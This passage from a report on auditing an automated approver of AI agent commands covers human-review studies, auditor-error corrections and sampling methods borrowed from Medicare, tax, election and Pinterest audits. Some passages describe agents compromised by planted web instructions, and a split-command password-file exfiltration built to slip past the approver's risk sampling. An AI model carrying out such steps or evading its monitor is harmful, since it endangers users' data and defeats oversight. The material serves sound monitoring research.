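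The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the approver in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Both stopped 137 commands, only the classifier stopped 800, only the testers stopped 6, and neither stopped 110. The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

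With so many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about plus or minus two percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. The study's design is a bigger source of doubt. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the result when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not guarding their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. The comparison also counts only misses, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, the late prompts may have gone mostly to testers who clicked fast.

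The 13.6% catch rate is for quick approvals in the middle of a task and shouldn't be used for audits. An auditor has no unfinished task waiting, can open the files a command would touch, and is paid to judge. Even ordinary users seem to look harder at plans than at permission prompts, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

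### Checking an agent's finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) was closer to an audit, giving 36 programmers time and tools to check code. Each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote a Python function, and the programmer could read it, run it, question the agent and edit the code before handing it over. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

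Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an auditor's stated confidence is a poor guide to which labels need a second look. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, though.

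Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six members. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An auditor's miss rate thus depends on the mistakes the approver makes, so a rate measured on one approver does not carry over to the next.

Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The size of the drop is very uncertain because only six people contributed to the second figure.

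*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of how a web-browsing agent shows its steps. In a test with 12 people, the new display helped them find errors faster but did not make their verdicts meaningfully more accurate, and it raised their confidence when they missed an error. When people in the team's studies accepted a wrong answer, it was often because the agent's process looked reasonable. An auditor who judges a command mainly from the agent's own account of it could make the same mistake.

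Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. The participants were doing tasks rather than auditing them, but the finding is still relevant because requests designed to deceive are among the most likely to have got past the approver.

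### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

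Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 specialists, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. Six of the specialists later read all 100 in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found in the laboratory by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, but less care in the clinic seems an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' mammograms there.

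Airport screeners show the effect too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had screeners check five sets of X-rayed bags, with weapons common only in the fourth. The screeners spotted weapons better in that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the last set, where weapons were rare again.

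Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to say one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change consistently. This reluctance increased about as much in professionals as in novices, and feedback after every case made the increase larger. The average effect may be inflated, because small studies reported the largest effects. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason they missed rare targets.

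If auditors behave like these searchers, how readily they call a case an error depends on how common errors are among the cases they review. Errors make up 1.6% of the harm-based audit in the running example and 0.2% of a uniform one, so the same auditor might mark a doubtful case as an error in the first and pass it in the second. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this concern about software that sorts mammograms into lists with more cancers than usual. But nearly all the evidence comes from people looking at images, and none of these studies measured the effect on people reading commands or payments.

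### Deference to a verdict on the screen

Radiologists also make mistakes by following a machine's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

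| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and did not use a deployed system. Still, even a much smaller drop would spoil an audit.

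Deference to a model also inflates its measured performance. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, and some of these people saw a language model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

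An auditor who defers to the approver marks its decisions as right, which lowers the measured error rate. Hiding the approver's verdict from the auditor is one of the better-supported remedies, and it is inexpensive. The organisation has to remove the approver's explanations as well as the verdict label. It also has to mix refusals into the queue, because if the queue contains only approvals, the auditor knows every verdict.

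In the protocol of *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators record their own judgment before they see the model's output, and an expert then settles the disagreements. The model was sometimes right about examples that the annotators had overlooked. However, nobody rechecks cases where the annotator and the model made the same mistake, so an approver's auditors should also send the expert a random sample of the cases where they agreed with the approver.

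An organisation can also measure how much its own auditors defer to the machine by showing only some of them the machine's answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) uses this design for court cases, with 204 evaluations in each group.

### How auditor errors change the measured rate

Let θ be the true false-approval rate, r the share of false approvals that the auditor condemns, and f the share of right approvals that the auditor wrongly condemns. The rate that the audit measures, m, is then made up of real errors caught and good decisions condemned:

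m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Expanding the right-hand side gives m = f + θ(r − f), and solving for the true rate gives

θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Choi and colleagues used a formula of the same form for model judges. The correction works as long as r is larger than f, meaning that the auditor is more likely to flag a bad decision than a good one.

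Dobi and colleagues show with an example how much a tiny f can distort a rare rate. If 0.1% of 100,000 approvals are false and the auditor catches them all, the auditor correctly condemns 100. If the auditor also condemns 0.1% of the 99,900 good ones, that adds about 100 more. The measured rate is then about 0.2%, twice the true rate, even though the auditor was right 99.9% of the time. Correcting for f gives (0.1999% − 0.1%) / (1 − 0.001) = 0.1%, the true rate.

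Missed errors bias the measured rate downward. An auditor who never rejects a good decision but misses 30% of false approvals would measure a true rate of 0.1% as 0.07%. Upper confidence bounds must therefore be divided by the share of false approvals the auditor catches. About 3,000 audits that find no errors put the bound at 0.1%, but if the auditor catches 70% of false approvals, the bound on the true rate is 0.14%. At the 39% catch rate of the programmers who checked an agent's code, it would be 0.26%.

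An auditor who catches 70% of wrong approvals (r) and wrongly condemns 0.1% of correct ones (f) would measure the error rate correctly on average only if the true rate were f / (1 − r + f), or 0.33%. The audit would understate higher rates and overstate lower ones. As errors become rarer, wrong condemnations outweigh misses, because misses remove only 30% of the true rate while wrong condemnations still add about 0.1 percentage points. At a true rate of 0.01%, this auditor would report nearly eleven times the true rate.

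When approvals carry unequal weights, a single wrong condemnation can greatly inflate the estimated number of false approvals. If auditors wrongly condemn 0.1% of correct approvals (f = 0.1%), about one harm-based audit in 14 would wrongly condemn a routine approval. That mistake would add 1,233 to the estimate, when the true number of false approvals is 210.

### Why the auditors' error rates must come from the same weighted sample

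Auditors probably make more mistakes on difficult requests, and a risk-based audit contains more of those. If auditors wrongly condemned 2% of the good high-stakes approvals, 0.5% of the good novel ones and 0.05% of the good routine ones, f would be 0.12% across all the good approvals in the month. Among the good approvals in the harm-based sample, most of which are high-stakes, the raw share wrongly condemned would be 1.5%.

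If the auditors catch every false approval, the weighted audit measures an error rate of 0.33% on average. Subtracting the correct f of 0.12% gives the true rate of 0.21%, but subtracting the raw 1.5% gives a negative rate. A test set of textbook cases would also give a wrong correction, because its f and r belong to a different mixture of cases. The difference can be large. In the mammogram study, the radiologists' catch rate was 88% in the laboratory and 70% in the clinic.

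The remedy is to have experts rejudge a random subsample of the audited cases, including those the auditors passed, without seeing the earlier labels. Each rechecked case then gets a weight of 1 / (audit probability × recheck probability). Dobi and colleagues recommend selecting these checks with the same probability sampling design as the main sample.

Even so, the correction is often too noisy to use. If f is 0.1%, checking 1,000 good approvals estimates it with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as f itself. Reducing that to 0.02 points takes about 25,000 good approvals. Estimating the catch rate, r, takes far fewer cases. If r is 70%, about 84 false approvals are enough for a standard error of five points, but a random audit may take years to find that many. Preventing wrong condemnations is usually better than subtracting them afterwards.

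### Second auditors and expert adjudication

Having an expert review every approval that auditors reject takes the least work of any way to prevent wrongful rejections, because auditors reject so few. The table compares several protocols for auditors who each catch 70% of false approvals and wrongly reject 0.1% of good ones. The true error rate is assumed to be 0.1%, the auditors' mistakes independent, and the expert always right.

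| Protocol | False approvals caught | Measured rate | Readings per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 70% | 0.17% | 1,000 |
| One auditor, expert rechecks condemned cases | 70% | 0.07% | 1,000, plus about 2 by the expert |
| Two auditors, either can condemn | 91% | 0.29% | 2,000 |
| Two auditors, both must condemn | 49% | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Two auditors, a third breaks ties | 78% | 0.08% | about 2,002 |
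| Two auditors, expert settles disagreements | 91% | 0.09% | 2,000, plus about 2 by the expert |

Adding a second auditor makes the measured error rate less accurate if either auditor alone can mark an approval as wrong, because twice as many correct approvals get marked as wrong. Having an expert decide the few cases where the auditors disagree brings the measured rate close to the true rate.

Real auditors' mistakes are not independent, so a second opinion helps less than the table implies. If half of each auditor's misses were cases that every ordinary auditor misses, two auditors and an expert would catch 82% rather than 91%. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but miss many of the hard-to-see ones consistently. A second auditor should therefore help more with errors missed through inattention than with subtle ones.

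The evidence from practice on using more than one reviewer is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compared a single reviewer with a majority vote of three trained reviewers, scoring both against experts' labels. The majority vote found about three percentage points more of the violations and wrongly condemned fewer items.

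### Planted cases with known answers

The most direct way to measure how many false approvals auditors catch is to plant known ones in the audit queue. Evans and colleagues suggested using their hidden mammograms to check radiologists routinely. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and alerts screeners as soon as they spot it. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain.

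Planted cases may also keep auditors alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding 50 known targets to 250 ordinary trials improved detection of the real targets. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind. Auditors who practise on planted file deletions may therefore get no better at noticing data leaks.

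*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planted cases against double reading at the same workload. Volunteers looked for simulated tumours, either in pairs or alone with enough planted targets that 44% of images contained one. With planted targets, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing gain in their ability to tell real targets from false ones. If an approver rarely errs, the extra false alarms could hurt the estimate of its error rate more than the extra catches help it, unless an expert rechecks the flagged cases.

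The evidence is therefore stronger for using planted cases to measure how often auditors miss errors than for using them to reduce those misses. Planted cases should be rare enough not to change the auditors' standards, resemble the approver's real mistakes, and be left out of the weighted estimate. They can't measure how often auditors miss kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant.

### Waiting to see what happens

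Later events sometimes expose an auditor's mistake, but a bad outcome doesn't prove that the earlier verdict was wrong. *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme* (Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues, 1989) reviewed 158 breast cancers diagnosed between two rounds of screening. Of these, 58% had shown no suspicious signs at the previous screening, 26% were missed then through observer or technical error, and 16% were invisible on X-rays even at diagnosis. Counting all 158 as misses would have made the number of mistakes look almost four times as large.

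Hindsight also changes auditors' verdicts. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis. An auditor who learns that a command deleted a database will probably find the warning signs obvious. The auditor should therefore judge the approval on what the approver could have known, record that verdict, and only then see the outcome. Waiting for outcomes is still worthwhile because some faults take weeks to appear, but approving a dangerous command is a false approval even if the command did no damage.

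### When the right verdict is disputed

Even careful reviewers can disagree when a judgment is subjective. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) recounts that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Choosing papers for a limited number of places is more subjective than judging most commands, but whether an agent may tidy up a shared folder can also be subjective. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result changed as they watched the agent work, and one participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable.

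Auditors can reduce such disputes by judging each request against the written policy in force at the time. At Pinterest, experts often find that items wrongly judged to violate policy are borderline, and Dobi and colleagues use these items to clarify the instructions. A written policy makes labels consistent, but the policy itself can still be wrong.

Auditors need a third answer for cases that remain unclear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked people to review an agent's actions and let them answer "Not sure". The organisation can then calculate the error rate twice, first counting all unclear approvals as right and then counting them all as false. In the harm-based audit, a typical sample gave an estimate of 117 false approvals. If four more high-stakes approvals and one routine approval were unclear, the estimate would range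 from 117 to about 1,360. Nearly all of the difference would come from the routine approval because of its large weight. Experts should therefore focus on the unclear cases with the largest weights.

Another option is to have several auditors judge each disputed case and record the share who would have refused it. If two out of five would have refused, the case counts as 0.4 of a false approval, and the bounds for partial errors described earlier still apply. The result is then the average share of auditors who would have refused each approved case, not the share of approvals that were wrong, and whoever publishes the figure has to label it that way.

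## What accounting, tax and public-payment audits show

For decades, accountants, election officials and government agencies have estimated errors from random samples, often giving some items a higher chance of selection than others. They have dealt with problems that simulations usually leave out, such as missing records, changing rules and people who cheat.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

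Many financial auditors use monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar in an account the same chance of selection. This makes them more likely to check a large invoice than a small one. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much a company has overstated eight invoices that total $115,000.

| Invoice | Recorded value | Dollars, numbered in order | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | set aside | 100% |
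| B | $25,000 | set aside | 100% |
| C | $9,000 | 1 to 9,000 | 90% |
| D | $500 | 9,001 to 9,500 | 5% |
| E | $7,500 | 9,501 to 17,000 | 75% |
| F | $3,000 | 17,001 to 20,000 | 30% |
| G | $8,000 | 20,001 to 28,000 | 80% |
| H | $2,000 | 28,001 to 30,000 | 20% |

1. The auditor chooses a sampling interval, here $10,000, and sets aside every invoice at least that large for a full check. Invoices A and B hold 74% of the money.
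2. The auditor numbers the dollars in the other six invoices from 1 to 30,000.
3. The auditor draws a random number between 1 and 10,000, say 7,600, and selects that dollar and every 10,000th dollar after it. Dollars 7,600, 17,600 and 27,600 belong to invoices C, F and G.
4. The auditor checks the whole of each selected invoice. Suppose C and G are right, but F should have been $2,400 instead of $3,000.
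5. F is overstated by a fifth, so the auditor counts a fifth of the $10,000 interval, or $2,000, as misstated. The Horvitz-Thompson formula gives the same answer, since $600 divided by 0.30 is $2,000.
6. The auditor adds any errors in A and B without weighting them. If A is $500 too high, the estimated overstatement is $2,500.

Shekhar and colleagues note that an auditor who wanted complete certainty would check items from the largest down and stop when the rest were too small to matter. Random selection lets the auditor stop much sooner but leaves a small chance of being wrong.

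Three draws are too few for a useful bound. Even if all three invoices had been right, the 95% upper bound on the misstatement would be about $19,000 of the $30,000. For a larger sample without errors, the bound is about three intervals, by the rule of three. An auditor who can tolerate a misstatement of $50,000 in a $1 million account therefore needs an interval of about $16,700, or 60 draws. Any errors raise the bound, and the auditor can calculate the higher figure with a method such as the Stringer bound.

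Monetary-unit sampling is poor at finding understatements. In this ledger, an invoice that the company recorded at $100 instead of $10,000 has a 1% chance of selection, and one recorded at zero has no chance. Similarly, auditors who sample an automated approver's decisions in proportion to estimated harm could miss a destructive command if its estimated harm is tiny. The minimum audit probability described earlier protects against this.

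### What the American auditing standard requires

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, sets the rules for audit sampling in *AS 2315*. Auditors must individually check any item for which they can't justify relying on a sample, such as one whose possible misstatement would be intolerable by itself. They may sample the rest, and must project the errors they find onto all the items from which they drew the sample.

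The PCAOB standard does not set a required numerical precision. Auditors decide how much misstatement they can tolerate and what risk of missing a larger amount they accept, and the standard gives 5% as an example of such a risk. In another example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in a company's internal checks tests 60 items and finds no failures. This result is good enough under the standard, and the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%, just within the limit. Under the standard, the auditor may find the risk unacceptable if two or more items fail, but a single failure already raises the exact bound to nearly 8%.

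Besides sampling in proportion to size, the standard allows auditors to choose items haphazardly, without a random draw, and evaluate the result by judgment. The inclusion probabilities of a haphazard sample are unknown, so auditors can't use it to calculate inverse-probability weights or a valid confidence bound. Under the standard, such a sample should be at least as large as an efficient statistical one, but increasing the sample size doesn't remove selection bias.

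Two of the standard's rules would suit an audit of an approver. If auditors can't test whether the company performed a required check on an item, they ordinarily count that item as a failure. And because a sample of recorded items can't reveal missing ones, auditors who suspect omissions have to sample from another source, such as shipping documents. An approver's log likewise omits any command that an agent ran without asking, so an auditor looking for those has to sample from the computer's record of what ran.

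The PCAOB also recognises that auditors may miss errors in the documents they examine, but says that planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The experiments on human reviewers give little reason to assume the same is true of approvers. Audit firms keep most of their results in confidential working papers, so the best evidence on how well their estimates perform still comes from research such as Neter and Loebbecke's repeated samples from real accounts.

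### How election audits limit the chance of confirming a wrong result

A risk-limiting audit checks whether the reported winner of an election really won. Officials first set the risk limit, such as 5%, which is the largest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong result. They draw paper ballots at random, read them by hand and update a lower confidence bound on the reported winner's share. They can stop once the bound exceeds one half. If it never does, they count every ballot. Because the bound comes from a confidence sequence, checking it after each ballot doesn't raise the risk. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that officials can also switch to a full count at any time without raising the risk.

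The number of ballots an election audit must examine depends on the margin of victory and the available records. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, explain that halving the margin roughly quadruples that number if officials only read the ballots, but only doubles it if they compare each ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. With a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, comparing individual ballots requires about 1,200 of them. Comparing whole batches in Connecticut would require more than 500,000.

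These guarantees depend on paper ballots and on a count of the ballots in each batch that doesn't rely on the voting machines. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in these counts can invalidate the audit if they are about as large as the margin. In their model of large states with moderate margins, counting the ballots in each batch takes 95% to 99% of the audit time. An approver's auditor needs an equally trustworthy list of decisions, so neither the agent nor the approver should be able to edit the log.

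### How Medicare measures improper payments

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays most claims with very little human checking. The *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), from CMS, the agency that runs the programme, covers traditional Medicare, which pays for each service separately. Of the 24,974 billed items from doctors, laboratories and similar providers in the audit sample, 18,900 had received no review, 6,044 an automated review, and only 30 a routine or complex review.

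Each year the agency draws a stratified random sample of claims and asks the providers for the supporting records. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, providers have 45 days to send them, though the agency can grant extensions. Reviewers then check whether each payment followed the rules on coverage, coding and payment. For the 2025 rate, the agency sampled 49,061 claims and reviewed 37,651. The claims it left out included those it had returned to the provider.

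| Type of claim | Share of payments | Claims reviewed | Improper payment rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient hospital stays | 27% | 8,750 | 3.1% | 2.8% to 3.5% |
| Other institutional care, such as nursing homes | 45% | 8,651 | 6.7% | 5.5% to 7.8% |
| Doctors, laboratories and similar services | 26% | 11,600 | 8.4% | 7.6% to 9.3% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 2% | 8,650 | 24.1% | 16.7% to 31.6% |
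| All claims | 100% | 37,651 | 6.55% | 5.9% to 7.2% |

CMS divides most types of claim into about 100 strata, based on the service provided. For some services with high total spending and very uneven error rates, such as home health care and hospices, it divides the strata further using a score for each provider, so that it can sample enough of the providers that are more likely to bill improperly. CMS weights the sampled claims and applies the ratio method described earlier to dollars instead of counts, scaling the result to the known spending.

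Medical equipment accounts for 2% of payments but receives 23% of reviews. This makes the error rate for equipment precise enough to use, but it makes the overall rate less precise. Judging by the published intervals, about three quarters of the variance in the overall rate comes from institutional care other than inpatient stays. If only the overall rate mattered, Neyman's rule would give that group about half of the reviews instead of 23%, and the overall interval would be about a sixth narrower.

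The White House budget office sets the federal precision rule in Circular A-123. The 2014 edition asked agencies to estimate improper payment rates to within 2.5 percentage points at 90% confidence, or 3 points at 95%. Medicare's overall estimate is much more precise, with a margin of at most 0.8 points in every yearly interval that CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* lists for 2015 to 2025. Medicare's equipment rate has a margin of about 7.5 points and would fail if the rule applied to it separately.

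Federal law also sets a 10% limit on the rate itself. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 2025 as the ninth year in a row below it. (The food-assistance programme, discussed later, goes further and penalises states for high error rates.)

The latest rate is 7.32%, or $33.96 billion, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026). That is $5 billion more than in 2025, but the underlying rate may not have risen. If the new interval is about as wide as the previous one, chance alone would produce a rate change this large about one time in ten. The previous year's fall from 7.66% to 6.55% is harder to attribute to chance.

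### How definitions and missing records affect the Medicare rate

The definition of an error can change the measured rate more than sampling error does. In the CMS data for 2025, missing or insufficient documentation accounts for 65% of improper payments. Some of those payments may have been for necessary care that the provider failed to document. If all of them were, and they were not counted as improper, the rate would fall from 6.55% to about 2.3%, far outside the published interval. An approver's auditors must also decide whether to count the unclear cases described earlier as errors.

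A change in the standard of review can also look like a change in performance. Medicare's measured error rate rose from 3.6% in 2008 to 12.4% in 2009, after CMS told reviewers to apply the rules on documentation and medical necessity more strictly. CMS had already changed the formula in 2004, when it began adding underpayments to overpayments. Before that it subtracted them, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. An organisation that rewrites its approval policy could avoid a false trend by having auditors judge one sample under both the old and the new policy.

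The rate doesn't measure fraud either. CMS warns that the payments it counts as correct may include fraud its reviewers missed. *Medicare Program Integrity*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, says nobody has estimated how much Medicare loses to fraud. It describes a laboratory owner convicted in October 2026 over more than $18 million in claims for respiratory tests, many of which the laboratory never performed. A provider who bills for tests it never performed may also fake the records, and reviewers see mostly what the provider sends. For the same reason, an approver's auditors should check an agent's explanations against files and system records that the agent couldn't change.

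### Tax audits that both recover money and measure evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of its audits to find unpaid tax. It also audits a random, stratified sample of returns to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could do both.

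The method first uses a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. It then groups returns with similar predictions and audits more returns from the groups with higher predictions. Because every group has some chance of selection and the method picks returns at random within each group, inverse-probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate for the whole population.

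Henderson and colleagues simulated several years of audits on returns that the IRS had already audited at random, so they knew what each audit would find. Their method recovered about as much money as methods designed only to recover money. Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions did well on revenue but gave biased estimates of the tax gap, because no audits tested the predictions used for the unaudited returns.

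In the running example, an auditor who uses all 1,000 labels on high-stakes approvals finds about 20 false ones, which caused 2,000 units of harm. That auditor learns nothing about the other 98,000 approvals, which contain 170 of the 210 false ones. An auditor who instead divides the labels between the two groups in the way that best measures harm finds false approvals responsible for about 1,465 units, 73% as much, but gets an unbiased estimate for all 100,000 approvals.

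There is less reason to drop random selection when auditing approvers than when auditing taxes, because a tax audit can recover the missing money, while an audit of a command that has already run may come too late to undo the damage. Random tax audits miss some hidden income, so the IRS raises its estimate of the tax gap. Medicare does not adjust its published rate for undetected fraud.

### What carries over to automated approvers

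Stratified sampling, known selection probabilities and a full check of the largest items work for any list of decisions. An approver's owner has an advantage over Medicare, because the requests are already in the approver's log, while Medicare has to wait for providers to send records.

Relative precision is harder to achieve for an approver because its errors are rarer. Medicare's rate is about 30 times the false-approval rate in the running example, and its margin of error is about a tenth of Medicare's rate. To match that relative precision, a uniform audit of the approver would need to check about 65,000 of the month's 100,000 approvals. The federal margin of three percentage points would be far too wide for an approver.

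Medicare can also pool a full year of claims because its rules and providers change slowly. The 2026 rate, which Hospice News reported in November, covers claims from July 2024 to June 2025. A developer might replace the model behind an approver several times in a year, and each new version needs its own estimate. If Medicare had to estimate each month's rate from a twelfth of the reviews, its margin of error would grow from about 0.65 percentage points to 2.3.

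Medicare and automated approvers both face people who adapt to their checks. KFF describes two owners of seven medical-equipment companies who moved fraudulent billing from one company to another to evade payment suspensions. But people who cheat Medicare have to bill through a registered provider and risk prison. Someone who plants instructions for an AI agent on a web page may be anonymous and can easily try again, so the approver's error rate could rise sharply within days of a successful attack.

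Splitting a fraud into small pieces doesn't defeat monetary-unit sampling. One false invoice for $60,000 and 100 false invoices for $600 each contain the same number of false dollars, so an auditor who samples one dollar in every $10,000 can expect to select six of them either way. This protection fails for an approver when a series of commands does more harm than the commands would separately. An attacker could have an agent copy a password file in one command, compress it in a second and upload it in a third. If each command is scored for risk separately, all three may get a low audit probability. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling whole sessions in proportion to the harm each could have done, although a session takes longer to judge than a single command.

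## Weighted sampling inside online platforms

Medicare publishes its error rate once a year, while the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates a similar rate every day from a weighted sample of what its users saw. YouTube and Meta publish comparable figures, and the payments company Stripe has described a way to measure how often its fraud system makes the opposite mistake of blocking good payments. These systems work on live traffic that changes from week to week, but the companies decide how much to reveal about them.

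### What Pinterest measures

Pinterest's safety models try to keep posts that break its rules away from users. Dobi and colleagues estimate how much gets past them. If post j had Cⱼ views on a given day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the post broke a particular policy and 0 if it didn't, their target is

Σ Cⱼ Yⱼ / Σ Cⱼ, summed over every post that anyone saw that day.

They call this share of views the prevalence of violations. It resembles a false-approval rate but counts views instead of decisions. One violating post with 50,000 views weighs as much as 50,000 violating posts with one view each, and a wrongly approved post that nobody saw doesn't count. If moderators remove a violating post after an hour, prevalence still includes its earlier views, although a log of final decisions would record a correct refusal. Prevalence is most similar to the misstated share in monetary-unit sampling, with views in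 place of dollars.

### How the daily sample works

1. The software gives each post a sampling weight, wⱼ = Cⱼ (sⱼ + ε), where sⱼ is a risk score from a safety model and ε is a small constant that keeps every post in the draw. (The general formula raises the views and the score to adjustable powers, but Pinterest uses a power of 1 for both.)
2. It draws the sample with the random keys described earlier, computing each post's key as −ln(U) / wⱼ, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This takes one pass through tens of millions of posts, and the software never holds more posts in memory than the day's label budget.
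3. A language model judges each sampled post against the written policy.
4. The software estimates the prevalence with the ratio form described earlier, Σ (Cⱼ Yⱼ / pⱼ) / Σ (Cⱼ / pⱼ), where pⱼ is the post's share of the total sampling weight.
5. It computes the standard error from how much the values Cⱼ (Yⱼ − estimate) / pⱼ vary across the sample, and reports the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

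Because pⱼ is proportional to views, the views cancel in step 4, and each sampled post counts in proportion to 1 / (sⱼ + ε). A violation with a risk score of 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

Step 5 uses the bell-curve interval, which fails when a sample contains few errors. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy, which makes failure less likely, and also runs a bootstrap to find days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. Liu (2019) describes similar sampling at YouTube in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* and warns that weighting by risk makes the problem worse, because it takes even fewer labels from the low-risk videos, where violations are already scarce. YouTube's analysts got better coverage from a stratified version of the Wilson interval.

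### How much the risk score helps

Dobi and colleagues tested the design on an artificial population of 300,000 posts, 0.5% of which were violations. They simulated 500 audits of 10,000 labels each. When they weighted posts by views alone, 0.5% of the sample were violations. Multiplying that weight by the risk score raised the share to 1.9% and made the range of estimates about 46% narrower, a reduction that would otherwise have taken 3.4 times as many labels. Squaring the score narrowed the range by about another 15%.

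An audit that finds many errors can still be imprecise. Raising the score to the fourth power produced a sample in which a fifth of the posts were violations, but it made the range 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring violations had very large weights.

Liu uses the square-root rule described earlier, weighting each video by its views times the square root of the probability that it is bad. This agrees with the simulation once we account for the fact that a risk score need not be a probability. In the artificial population, the probability of a violation and its square root both rise much faster than the score.

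The simulation also shows that Kish's effective sample size can be an unreliable warning. With squared scores it fell to 8% of the number of labels, although the estimates had become more precise. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse at recognising violations, the range widened by 63%, but the Kish figure hardly changed. The share of violations in the sample was a better signal, falling from 1.9% to 0.8%. Pinterest monitors both this share and the Kish figure. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth throughout, as the theory predicts.

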